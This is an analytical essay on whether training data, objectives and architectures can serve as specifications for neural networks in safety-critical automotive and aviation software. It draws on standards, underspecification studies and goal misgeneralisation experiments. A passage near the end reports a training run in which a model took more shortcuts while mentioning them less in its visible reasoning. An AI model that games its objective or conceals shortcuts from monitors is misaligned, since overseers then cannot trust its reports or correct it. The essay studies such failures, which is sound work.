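The standard's four error-handling methods show how the weighting works, although they are not among those scored. At ASIL D, the standard highly recommends two of them (redundant software running in parallel, and shutting down less important functions first) and recommends the other two, so the weights add up to 6. A team that could use everything except redundancy would score 4/6, or 0.67. At ASIL A, the standard makes no recommendation about redundancy. If we count that as zero, the same team would score 1.

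Salay and Czarnecki calculated separate scores for verification methods, which examine the design and code, and for testing methods, and averaged each over the four ASILs:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Engineers lose about half of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods when they have no specification. Without interpretability, they lose about three quarters of the verification methods but almost none of the testing methods, since most tests need only inputs and outputs. A neural network often lacks both, a case the table doesn't include. If lacking a second property never makes a new method usable, the scores for that case are at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

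These numbers measure recommendations, not how many faults engineers would find. A highly recommended method counts double but may not be twice as useful, and one good inspection might be as useful as several of the other methods. The scores varied little between ASILs (standard deviation at most 0.03), but other engineers might still disagree with Salay and Czarnecki about which methods remain usable.

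A bigger problem with using the scores to settle whether a training set is a specification is that the first row assumes there is no specification, then measures the effect of not having one. Banks and Ashmore could accept every number in the table and reply that reviewing data as requirements would bring back some of the lost methods.

An earlier count in the 2017 paper found that about 40% of the standard's techniques for individual software units do not apply to machine learning at all. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2022) repeats this as 40% of "software safety methods", but the count covered only 34 of the 75 techniques in that part of the standard. Losing some of the 34 matters little. For example, one forbids programmers to use the same variable name twice, which is irrelevant to a trained network because it has no variable names.

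### Are written requirements any better?

Defenders of training data can reply that ordinary requirements are also incomplete, and that engineers often explain them with examples. Spanfelner and colleagues themselves describe an airbag whose designers had a complete rule, based on acceleration, and apparently implemented it correctly. The airbag opened when a pothole produced the same acceleration as an accident, which led to an actual accident. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the case in 2009.

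The airbag rule was wrong, but it did specify what the airbag should do at a pothole. Before anyone built the airbag, a reviewer could have asked what else besides a crash produces that much acceleration. Suppose the designers had instead chosen to train a network on 10,000 recordings of crashes and normal driving, none of which included a bad pothole. A reviewer might notice that potholes were missing, but she could not check how the network would respond to one, because its response would not be determined until somebody trained it.

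A rule applies to new cases through the meaning of its words, but somebody or something has to interpret an example before it can apply to them. Take a picture of a woman in a red coat on a pavement, labelled "pedestrian". The label might apply to anybody on foot, anything upright on a pavement, or any red coat, including one on a mannequin. People easily choose the right reading because they already know what a pedestrian is. Training leaves one of these readings in the network's parameters, but the network is what engineers need a specification to check.

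Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that rules also need interpretation. They suggest that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up, is very likely a pedestrian, though some pedestrians don't fit this description. Like the dictionary definitions that Delseny and colleagues tried, this rule relies on words that are just as hard to define in pixels, which Salay and Czarnecki call the "grounding" problem. So a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 10 metres also relies on the reader to know what a pedestrian is.

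So it matters who does the interpreting. An inspector can read the pedestrian requirement and decide on the right answer for a new picture without consulting the network. She can do the same with labelled pictures if she already understands what they show, but then her understanding serves as the specification and the pictures illustrate it. The objection is therefore very strong against a training set on its own, but much weaker against one that people read alongside written requirements, which is roughly what Banks and Ashmore proposed.

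Car companies already judge their data by an outside standard. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which a company looks for wrong predictions and labels once its system is in use, sends them to annotators, and retrains the network on the corrected data. They report that Tesla's flywheel had collected data from more than nine billion miles of driving by early 2026. A company could not call a label wrong if the dataset were the final authority on what was right.

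### Requirements for the data

Salay and Czarnecki, the Waterloo researchers, would allow machine learning in cars, but they propose a check at the start of each project. Engineers would have to choose ordinary programming if they could specify the safety requirement completely and a programmed component would be acceptable. Salay and Czarnecki think "detect obstacles within 10 metres" would meet these conditions, using radar or laser sensors, but "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" would not. They ask teams that do use machine learning to write the strongest partial specification they can of the component's behaviour, along with requirements for the data. By 2022, Mohseni and colleagues were describing it as common practice to fill part of the specification gap with data specifications and coverage.

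ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a learned system can be dangerous without malfunctioning. Spanfelner and colleagues describe a radar-based braking system that mistakes drinks cans or gully covers for cars because the radar cannot measure height. They propose that engineers estimate how often such mistakes would violate a safety goal, and accept the system if the rate is low enough. A later standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that these include hazards from an insufficient specification as well as from the limits of a sensor.

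ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification". Its introduction says that AI has too many uses, and is changing too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Each project must instead make its own argument that the AI in its vehicle is safe enough.

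*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says engineers should derive the safety requirements for an AI system from sources that include the functions it must perform, the definition of its inputs, safety analyses, and any shortcomings found once it is in operation. The training set is not among the listed sources, and a separate clause covers data.

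According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the dataset has its own V-model of development. Engineers write requirements for it, design it, collect and label the data, verify the result against the requirements, and validate it against the intended use. They derive the dataset's requirements from the AI safety requirements and from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Engineers therefore judge the dataset against requirements, as they do code. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a recent shift towards treating data as "safety-critical artifacts equivalent to traditional software code".

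ISO/PAS 8800 addresses much of the complaint about poor datasets. Under the standard, a complete dataset must cover the defined inputs and the safety-critical scenarios, so it must include both the night scenes and the running child. Maintenance deals with drift. Independence means keeping information from leaking between the training and test sets, as happens when a team puts neighbouring frames of one video into both. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of two public map-making datasets whose training and test sets often covered the same places. When researchers separated the sets geographically, measured performance fell significantly.

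However good a dataset is, it contains no answers for the inputs it lacks. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers have to rely on the safety requirements and the project's own argument for those inputs, so it matters where the requirements come from. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and other targets for the AI component. The paper says this has not been done for Level 3 systems, which drive the car themselves but can ask the driver to take over. Spanfelner and colleagues described a similar gap in 2012 between a car's safety goals and the requirements for its software. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, fourteen months after publishing it.

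## Do the objective, data and architecture fix what a network does?

Banks and Ashmore attributed a network's answers for unlabelled inputs to the data, the learning algorithm and the network's structure together. This suggests that the data, the loss and the architecture may jointly specify the network, even if none of them does so alone, which is a stronger position than treating the data as requirements. For it to be true, the three would at least have to determine what the network does with unlabelled inputs.

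### Fifty-six cases without labels

Suppose a team trains a small network to decide whether an aircraft's cabin door may unlock. The network receives eight yes/no signals, such as whether the wheels are carrying weight and whether the parking brake is on. These have $2^8 = 256$ possible combinations. The team labels 200 of them "unlock" or "stay locked", and the loss is the number of labelled cases the network gets wrong.

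A network with zero loss gives the labelled answer in all 200 cases. In each of the other 56 it can give either answer, so the number of ways to complete the list is

$$2^{56} = 72{,}057{,}594{,}037{,}927{,}936 \approx 7.2 \times 10^{16}.$$

All of these have a loss of zero, so the loss can't distinguish the one that is right in all 56 cases from the one that is wrong in all 56. Only about one in two billion is right in at least 50.

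The architecture could help by making most of the completions impossible. A single artificial neuron, for example, adds up weighted signals and compares the total with a threshold, so it cannot follow the rule "unlock if exactly one of these two signals is on", whatever its weights. But the networks that engineers use are rarely so limited. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained ordinary image networks on these labels without adjusting any settings. A small version of the Inception network matched the random labels on 100% of the training pictures but scored only 9.8% on new ones, about what guessing would achieve. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger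 Inception network got 95% of the random labels right.

"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" also proves that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each, so an architecture like this doesn't restrict how the network labels its training set.

More examples don't always narrow the choice either. Suppose the door team collects examples only at the gate, where the wheels carry weight and the brake is on, and in cruise, where neither is true. The two signals agree in 128 of the 256 combinations, and the team labels all 128, using "unlock" whenever both signals are on. At least four rules then have zero loss: unlock when the wheel signal is on, when the brake signal is on, when both are on, or when either is on.

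The rules give different results when the aircraft taxis, because the wheels carry weight but the brake is off. A network that follows the wheels, or accepts either signal, will unlock the door. If somebody sets the brake by mistake in flight, a network that follows the brake will unlock it. Only the rule that requires both signals keeps the door locked each time. Another million recordings from the gate and from cruise would not reveal the difference, and neither would a held-out test set from the same recordings, because all four rules would score 100% on them.

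### How training picks one

If training were equally likely to pick any of the $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ completions, a network would on average get half of the 56 unlabelled cases right. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, examined almost the same situation. Their networks had seven yes/no inputs, and they labelled 64 of the 128 possible cases, which left $2^{64}$ (about $2 \times 10^{19}$) functions that fit. A learner that chose among these at random did no better than chance on the unlabelled cases, but real networks did much better whenever the function they had to learn was simple. The networks' tendency to favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well is called inductive bias.

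To measure the bias, Mingard and colleagues filled a network with random parameters 100 million times, without training it, and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability $P(f)$ of a function $f$ fell steeply as its complexity $K(f)$ rose. (They measured complexity by how far a compression method could shorten the function's list of 128 answers.) With constants $a$ and $b$, the relationship was roughly

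$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}.$$

The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. A simplicity bias this steep roughly offsets their greater number, which is why training can still produce a simple function.

Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias by drawing the starting parameters from a range eight times as wide. The architecture stayed the same and the networks still learnt all 64 labelled cases, but they did significantly worse on the other cases when the target was simple. The width of that range affects behaviour but is not part of the data, the loss or the architecture, so the usual list of those three is incomplete.

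A bias towards simple functions is also different from a bias towards correct ones. In these experiments, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target. In the door example, "follow the wheels" needs one signal and the safe rule needs two, so a bias towards simplicity could well favour a dangerous rule.

The architecture also affects the choice. When Zhang and colleagues used the true CIFAR10 labels, the small Inception network and a plainer network with three layers of 512 neurons both got 100% of the training pictures right. On new pictures, Inception scored 86% and the plainer network 52%. Both were trained without the usual measures against overfitting, so those measures don't explain why Inception did well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses these experiments and describes such a learning algorithm as one that "does not have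 a simple model class, yet generalizes well". People choose architectures like Inception because they suit photographs, so the bias partly follows someone's intention. That intention concerns pictures in general and doesn't settle what a particular product should do with a particular picture.

An example with two weights shows the effect of the optimiser and the starting point. Suppose the output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the only training example has both signals equal to 1 and a desired output of 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it exactly. Because the signals are equal, gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes from its starting value.

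| Starting weights | Optimiser | Final weights | Output when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Gradient descent | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 0 | Gradient descent | 2.5 and −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 and 0 | Adjusts only the first weight | 2 and 0 | 2 |

All three results have zero loss. They differ only on an input that separates the two signals, and nothing in the example favours one result over another.

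Large networks have the same freedom on a much greater scale. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimiser affects what kind of solution a network reaches as well as how fast it gets there. They say that the field has mostly judged optimisers by speed, so the optimiser's influence on behaviour is usually a side effect of choosing a fast one. They would like researchers to design optimisers that produce particular properties in the solution, so that engineers could build some of their intentions into the optimiser.

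### Fifty networks with the same score

Testing on held-out examples eliminates most absurd fits. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied how much the remaining fits can still differ. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

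One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. Infections in the model at first grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early data therefore determine the difference between $\beta$ and $1/D$ but neither value separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.3 per day both when $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ and when $\beta = 0.35$ and $D = 20$. The two versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that 23% of the population will be infectious at the peak and the second predicts 58%. D'Amour and colleagues found fits whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart, depending on the value of $D$ at which the computer started its search.

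They then trained an image network called ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection, and finished its training 30 times with different seeds and starting values for the final stage. They ran all the networks on the ordinary ImageNet test and several "stress tests". Some stress tests used artificially damaged versions of the same pictures, and another, ObjectNet, used photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

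| Test | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its score on the damaged ones.

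All 50 ResNet-50 networks fell from about 76% to about 20% on pixelated pictures, and the seed changed the score by only a few points either way. This gives some support to the view that the data, loss and architecture specify the network, since they apparently fix its average score fairly closely, even on strange pictures.

But a behavioural specification has to cover individual outputs, and the networks agreed much less on those. On average, two ResNet-50 networks classified 16% of the ordinary test pictures differently, and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures. For BiT, a larger network trained on more data, the figures were 6% and 25%. If two networks with the same objective, data and architecture classify a picture differently, those three things can't have determined the classification.

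D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in systems closer to practical use. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training set than on the standard test. In another experiment, they trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All the versions were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but the correlation between each version's associations of gender with profession and US employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

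Some failures occur even when the objective, data and architecture do fix what a network does. D'Amour and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The ink helped to predict the labels in the training pictures, so the network had to use it to reach a lower loss, and changing the seed would probably not have prevented this. Anyone who takes the objective, data and architecture to be the specification would have to accept the reliance on ink as correct.

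### The right reward and the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, engineers train a program, called an agent, without labelled answers by letting it act and scoring the results. The scoring formula, called the reward, might seem a better candidate for a specification than labelled answers because it applies in any situation the agent meets.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it gets 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the enemies and obstacles on the way. The reward formula was correct throughout. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent stays competent in new conditions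 but acts as though it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

The researchers produced the same effect in mazes. One agent learnt to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent got a reward for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

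These agents behaved consistently across random seeds. So the objective, data and architecture can reliably determine a behaviour even when it is the wrong one. This makes it harder to claim that they count as a specification as long as they determine the result.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly increased how often the agent went for it. But to do this, a designer has to realise that the coin's position might vary and that the coin is what matters. Both pieces of knowledge come from outside the original objective, data and architecture.

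Designers may also find it hard to list the possible alternatives. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simpler version of the yellow-line maze, in which training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, and trained more than 1,000 agents. When they tested 100 agents that differed only in their seeds, most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. With a green line, many of the same agents chose the line and others chose the gem. Most were still good at navigating. (A trained agent typically reached an object in about 4 steps, against 96 for one that moved at random.)

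Computers store an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents on black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. The apparent preference for colour over shape was at least partly an arbitrary preference for one grid. Someone who watched the game on a screen and tried to list everything the agent might have learnt would probably have missed this.

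Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found rare exceptions. Only one of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line combined good navigation with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. A team that trained ten agents would probably not see one like it. They warn that their mazes may be too simple to represent larger systems, and that repeating such an experiment on the most advanced models would be infeasible.

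The choice of objective can reduce the problem. The usual objective averages the reward over all training levels. Suppose the coin is at the end in 990 levels out of 1,000 and elsewhere in the other ten. An agent that always runs to the end, and misses the coin in those ten, averages 9.9 points out of a possible 10. Training that only approximately maximises the average may well settle on this agent. *Regret* is the gap between the best reward available on a level and the reward the agent gets. This agent's regret is zero on the 990 levels but 10 on each of the other ten, so an objective that penalises the worst regret would give it a large penalty.

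*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the worst expected regret. In the paper's grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than the standard method, though they did not always find the policy that minimises worst expected regret. This shows that people can put more of their intention into an objective than they usually do, but the benefit still depends on which levels the training program can generate. If the program always puts the coin at the end, a policy that runs to the end has no regret on any level.

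### When the data favour the right answer

In most of these examples, the wrong solution fitted the training data as well as the right one, or nearly as well. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), which labels one diagram "Perfect specification is not enough", argues that training might produce a wrong solution even when it fits the data slightly worse than the right one.

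Their argument uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. The theory treats learning as Bayesian inference, which gives every setting of the parameters a probability that depends on how well it fits the data. Take a simple solution that is wrong and a more complex one that the designers intended. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the extra average loss of the simple solution, $\Delta\lambda$ the extra complexity of the intended one, and $n$ the number of examples. Leaving out smaller terms,

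$$\ln \frac{p(\text{simple})}{p(\text{intended})} \approx \Delta\lambda \ln n - n\,\Delta\ell.$$

Suppose $\Delta\ell = 0.01$ and $\Delta\lambda = 5$. With 1,000 examples, the right-hand side is about $34.5 - 10 = 24.5$, so the simple solution is favoured by more than ten billion to one. With 10,000 examples, it is about $46 - 100 = -54$, so the intended solution is overwhelmingly favoured. The switch happens at around 4,200 examples.

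So more data can correct the preference only if the examples distinguish the two solutions. If the door team collects data only at the gate and in cruise, $\Delta\ell$ is zero for the rule that follows the wheels. The second term then disappears and the first keeps growing, so more examples of the same kind would strengthen the preference for the simpler rule.

The formula applies to Bayesian inference, which nobody uses to train large networks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable parameters, though they cite several experiments in which the theory was a useful guide to how networks develop. For now, this is only a plausible mechanism. There is much more direct evidence, including the experiments with seeds, for their more general point that networks with equal training loss can work differently inside and therefore behave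 differently on new inputs.

### Writing down the seed as well

A defender can answer most of these objections by making the list of ingredients longer. If the team also fixes the starting parameters, the optimiser, the order of the examples, the seed and every other setting, training is only arithmetic and ends with the same parameters every time. In practice the team must also fix the software and hardware, because computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. The full list determines the network's answer for every possible input, including the 56 unlabelled cases.

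This is true, so the list covers untested inputs, as a specification should. But any network produced by following the list conforms to it, just as the faulty sorting routine conformed to its source code. Suppose seed 7 produces a network that keeps the cabin door locked during taxiing, and seed 8 produces one that unlocks it. Each network is what its own list determines, so an inspector with only the two lists could confirm that the team had followed them, but would have no reason to reject either network.

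A complete list of what fixes a network's behavior is therefore a procedure for building the network. Investigators could use it to rebuild a network after an accident, but they would need a separate standard to decide whether the network had done the right thing.

If a team chooses a seed by testing the trained networks, the test is the standard, and the seed adds nothing to it. Suppose the team trains 50 networks from different seeds, tests each one on taxiing, and keeps seed 7 because that network passed. The choice of seed then reflects something the team wanted, but the team could apply the same test to seed 8 or to a network with a different architecture.

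Conventional source code and a training run are both construction procedures. One difference is that people can read source code and object to what it will do before anyone compiles it. A programmer can work out from a sorting routine what it will do with a given list, but nobody can work out from a dataset and a seed what the network will do with a given input, except by carrying out the training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI development to industrial chemistry, in which engineers control the ingredients and conditions to get a predictable product. AI engineers can often predict the final loss in this way, but they don't know the system's exact properties in advance.

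There is a better way to defend the objective, which is to separate it from the procedure. Instead of asking what a training run produces, engineers could ask for a function $f$ whose expected loss is as low as possible under the conditions of use:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

Here $P$ describes how often each input $X$ occurs with each correct answer $Y$. A network fails this standard if its loss is too high, and engineers can use new samples to estimate how badly it fails. D'Amour and colleagues similarly describe a held-out test as a guarantee about a network's overall performance on future data from the same source. The objective is therefore part of a genuine behavioural specification, but a statistical one that allows individual errors as long as the average is good.

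But the requirement now depends mostly on $P$ and $Y$, and neither of them is in the training set. For the cabin door, somebody has to include taxiing in $P$ and decide that the correct answer there is "stay locked". Once they write that down, they can check any network against it, however they trained the network.

### The objective people meant and the one they ran

Even a well-chosen objective is a standard only if the computer uses the formula its designers meant it to use. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which the computer used a different one. Models like Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer. Google penalised the model for shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, but accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well.

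Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that, over the course of training, characteristics of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The report adds, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), that such words stayed about equally common in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning. That comparison is good evidence that the misplaced penalty caused the model to mention fewer of its shortcuts. However, the run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

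The model could have reduced the penalty on its reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts, which would have left it fewer to write about, or by writing about them less. Training moved it toward writing about them less. The formula did not distinguish between the two, much as the loss in the door example did not distinguish between following the wheels and requiring both signals.

Google's training code penalised certain words in the model's reasoning, and the model came to use those words less. If the objective as run were the specification, Google would have had nothing to correct. Google could call the penalty an accident only because its staff knew what they had meant to penalise. An outside inspector could reach the same conclusion only if the staff had recorded their intention somewhere other than in the training code.

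## Does it matter that nobody designed the network's internal parts?

Google's staff could compare the penalty with what they had intended, but they could not have checked an individual number inside the trained model this way, because nobody had intended that number to do anything in particular. This suggests another argument that a learned system has no specification, based on the network's internal parts rather than on gaps in its data.

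The aviation industry formally raised the problem in 2021, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns*. This was the first publication of a joint committee that SAE and EUROCAE had set up in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. The committee reviewed existing standards to find where they would fail for machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, the concerns include gaps in training data, behaviour that is hard to predict, and models "defined by data", for which engineers struggle to capture requirements, trace them and represent the design explicitly.

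In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE contrasted conventional software, which people design for other people to follow, with learned systems, in which the machine develops the low-level design. People cannot directly understand that design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs". The committee still expects system-level requirements for performance and data quality, and it does not conclude that learned systems have no specification. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists the committee's own standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

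### Finding code that nobody asked for

In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) explain why teams trace the internal parts of software to requirements even when tests show that the software does its job. A trace is often just a requirement number in a comment above a piece of code. It doesn't prove that the code is right, but it makes somebody think about why the code is there. Code with no requirement may be useless, or it may do something nobody wanted.

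Ordinary tests are bad at finding unwanted code, because testers test what the requirements mention. Suppose a conventional program should unlock an aircraft's cabin door only if the wheels carry weight and the parking brake is on. During development, a programmer adds a test switch that also unlocks the door, and forgets to remove it. The program now computes

$$\text{unlock} = (\text{wheels} \land \text{brake}) \lor \text{test switch},$$

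where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". The testers have no requirement about a switch, so they leave it off, and the program passes every test.

Structural coverage analysis is meant to catch this. It records which parts of the code the tests exercised. For Level A software, DO-178C requires a strict version called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must make every condition both true and false and show that each can change the result by itself. The test switch was never on, so the analysis shows a gap. An engineer looks for a requirement that explains the switch, finds none and removes it. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) similarly treats a gap in coverage as a sign that requirements are missing or that the code has unspecified behaviour.

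MC/DC is practical because it needs far fewer tests than trying every combination of signals. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, show that a decision that requires all $n$ signals to be on needs only $n+1$ tests, one with every signal on and one with each signal off. For eight signals, that is nine tests instead of 256. Still, in a 1999 survey they cite, 74% of respondents called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. But they also cite a case study in which the extra tests found important errors.

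Their paper quotes the official reasons for the analysis under DO-178B, the standard's previous edition. One is to help show that the software has no unintended functions. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) notes that the guidance accompanying DO-178C gives the same reason.

### One input can run the whole network

A single artificial neuron could replace the door program. It adds 1 if the wheels carry weight, 1 if the brake is on and 2 if the test switch is on, and it unlocks the door if the total is more than 1.5. This neuron behaves exactly like the faulty program, but its code only multiplies, adds and compares, so one test runs every line. Two tests, one for each outcome, satisfy even MC/DC, and neither has to turn the test switch on.

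The fault is in the switch's weight, but coverage analysis only measures which code runs. The coverage report would be the same if training had set that weight to 0, which would make the neuron safe.

Larger networks have the same problem. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a single test case can achieve 100% code coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. *DeepXplore* (2017) found that ten randomly chosen inputs covered all the code in each of several networks. It proposes neuron coverage instead, which counts the neurons that the tests strongly activate. By that measure, the same ten inputs never covered more than 34% of a network.

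Neuron coverage is harder to satisfy, but it's unclear what an engineer should conclude when tests leave some neurons uncovered. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, argue that criteria like MC/DC become either trivial or intractable for networks, depending on the type of neuron. Neurons that use the smooth function tanh have no branches, so the criteria are trivial to meet. The more common ReLU neurons pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with zero, so each can be on or off. Three hundred of them have up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is too many to test.

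Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka also make the more basic objection that nobody can make a neuron have a particular meaning, though researchers can study it afterwards and guess. In an ordinary program, each condition describes a situation the programmer had in mind, such as the brake being on. If the tests never activate neuron 212, an engineer learns something about the tests, but she can't look up which situation the neuron was meant to represent, because nobody chose one.

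Covering more of the network's internal states could mislead testers. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports preliminary experiments with criteria that divide those states finely. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, appeared throughout the divided space, while natural examples were very sparse. Testers who target the uncovered states may therefore find many errors without learning much about how the network behaves in ordinary use.

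### From missing reasons to a missing specification

According to *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, unintended behaviour in ordinary airborne software is associated with an identifiable feature, such as specific lines of code, but in a learned system it may emerge from the data. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to networks because layers, neurons and weights are not design choices that anyone can trace to specific requirements.

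Someone who wanted to conclude from this that a network has no specification could argue as follows:

1. Engineers can rule out unintended functions only by comparing each internal part with the reason for it.
2. A part has such a reason only if somebody designed it.
3. Nobody designed the neurons and weights of a trained network.
4. Engineers therefore cannot rule out unintended functions in a network.
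5. A network therefore has no specification.

The last step doesn't follow. A behavioural specification doesn't determine a system's internal structure, so a network could have such a specification even if nobody could give a reason for any of its weights. The argument would work only if "specification" meant a design description.

People do design part of the network's inside, because they choose the layers, often for good reasons. Image networks commonly apply the same small filter to every region of a picture because a runway sign looks much the same on the left as on the right. These choices provide a partial design description, but it doesn't cover the weights. Aravantinos and Diehl think the description has to stop somewhere like this because engineers who could break the task down fully would not need a network. Banks and Ashmore gave much the same reason. Aravantinos and Diehl attribute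 the limit to the tasks people use networks for, not to networks as such.

Engineers and regulators already trust several things whose parts nobody designed, or whose design they never see. This counts against the remaining claim, that engineers need to know the reason for each part.

### Compilers and other generators

Compilers produce machine instructions that no person wrote, and some of them look strange. Division is slow on many processors, so when a program divides a whole number by 10, the compiler may have it multiply by 3,435,973,837 instead, then divide by $2^{35}$, which is fast, and discard the remainder. The multiplier appears in none of the program's requirements, and a reviewer who came across it might think it was a mistake.

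But she can find out why the number 3,435,973,837 is there. It is $2^{35}/10$, or 3,435,973,836.8, which the compiler has rounded up. For an input of 70, the result is $70 \times 3{,}435{,}973{,}837 / 2^{35}$, which is slightly more than 7, so the program returns 7. The compiler produced the number from the instruction "divide by 10" in the source program, which a person wrote for a reason.

The source program therefore stands in for design intent. Any correct compiler must produce machine code that does what the source specifies, and testers can check whether the code does so. At Level A, DO-178C also calls for developers to verify any machine code they can't trace directly to the source. A team that wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it must qualify the tool by showing that it meets requirements of its own.

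Aravantinos and Diehl treat training as a generator of this kind. The training software needs only the dataset, the architecture and what they call the learning configuration, which includes the loss, the settings and the random seed. They therefore suggest replacing the low-level requirements and the software architecture with these three.

The training objective and dataset can replace low-level requirements as a guide to building the network, but not as a standard for testing it. Aravantinos and Diehl accept that their scheme has no low-level tests, because no low-level requirements remain to test against. A source program that divides 70 by 10 should return 7 whichever compiler the team uses, but a dataset doesn't determine the correct output for an unlabelled input.

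Qualifying the training software would not help much either, because it would show only that the optimiser reduces the loss as intended. The skin-lesion network that relied on doctors' ink marks could have come from a qualified optimiser, since using the ink reduced the loss. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, European guidance calls for qualification only if the applicant claims credit for the training process, and recommends relying on that process as little as possible.

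### Numbers with requirements of their own

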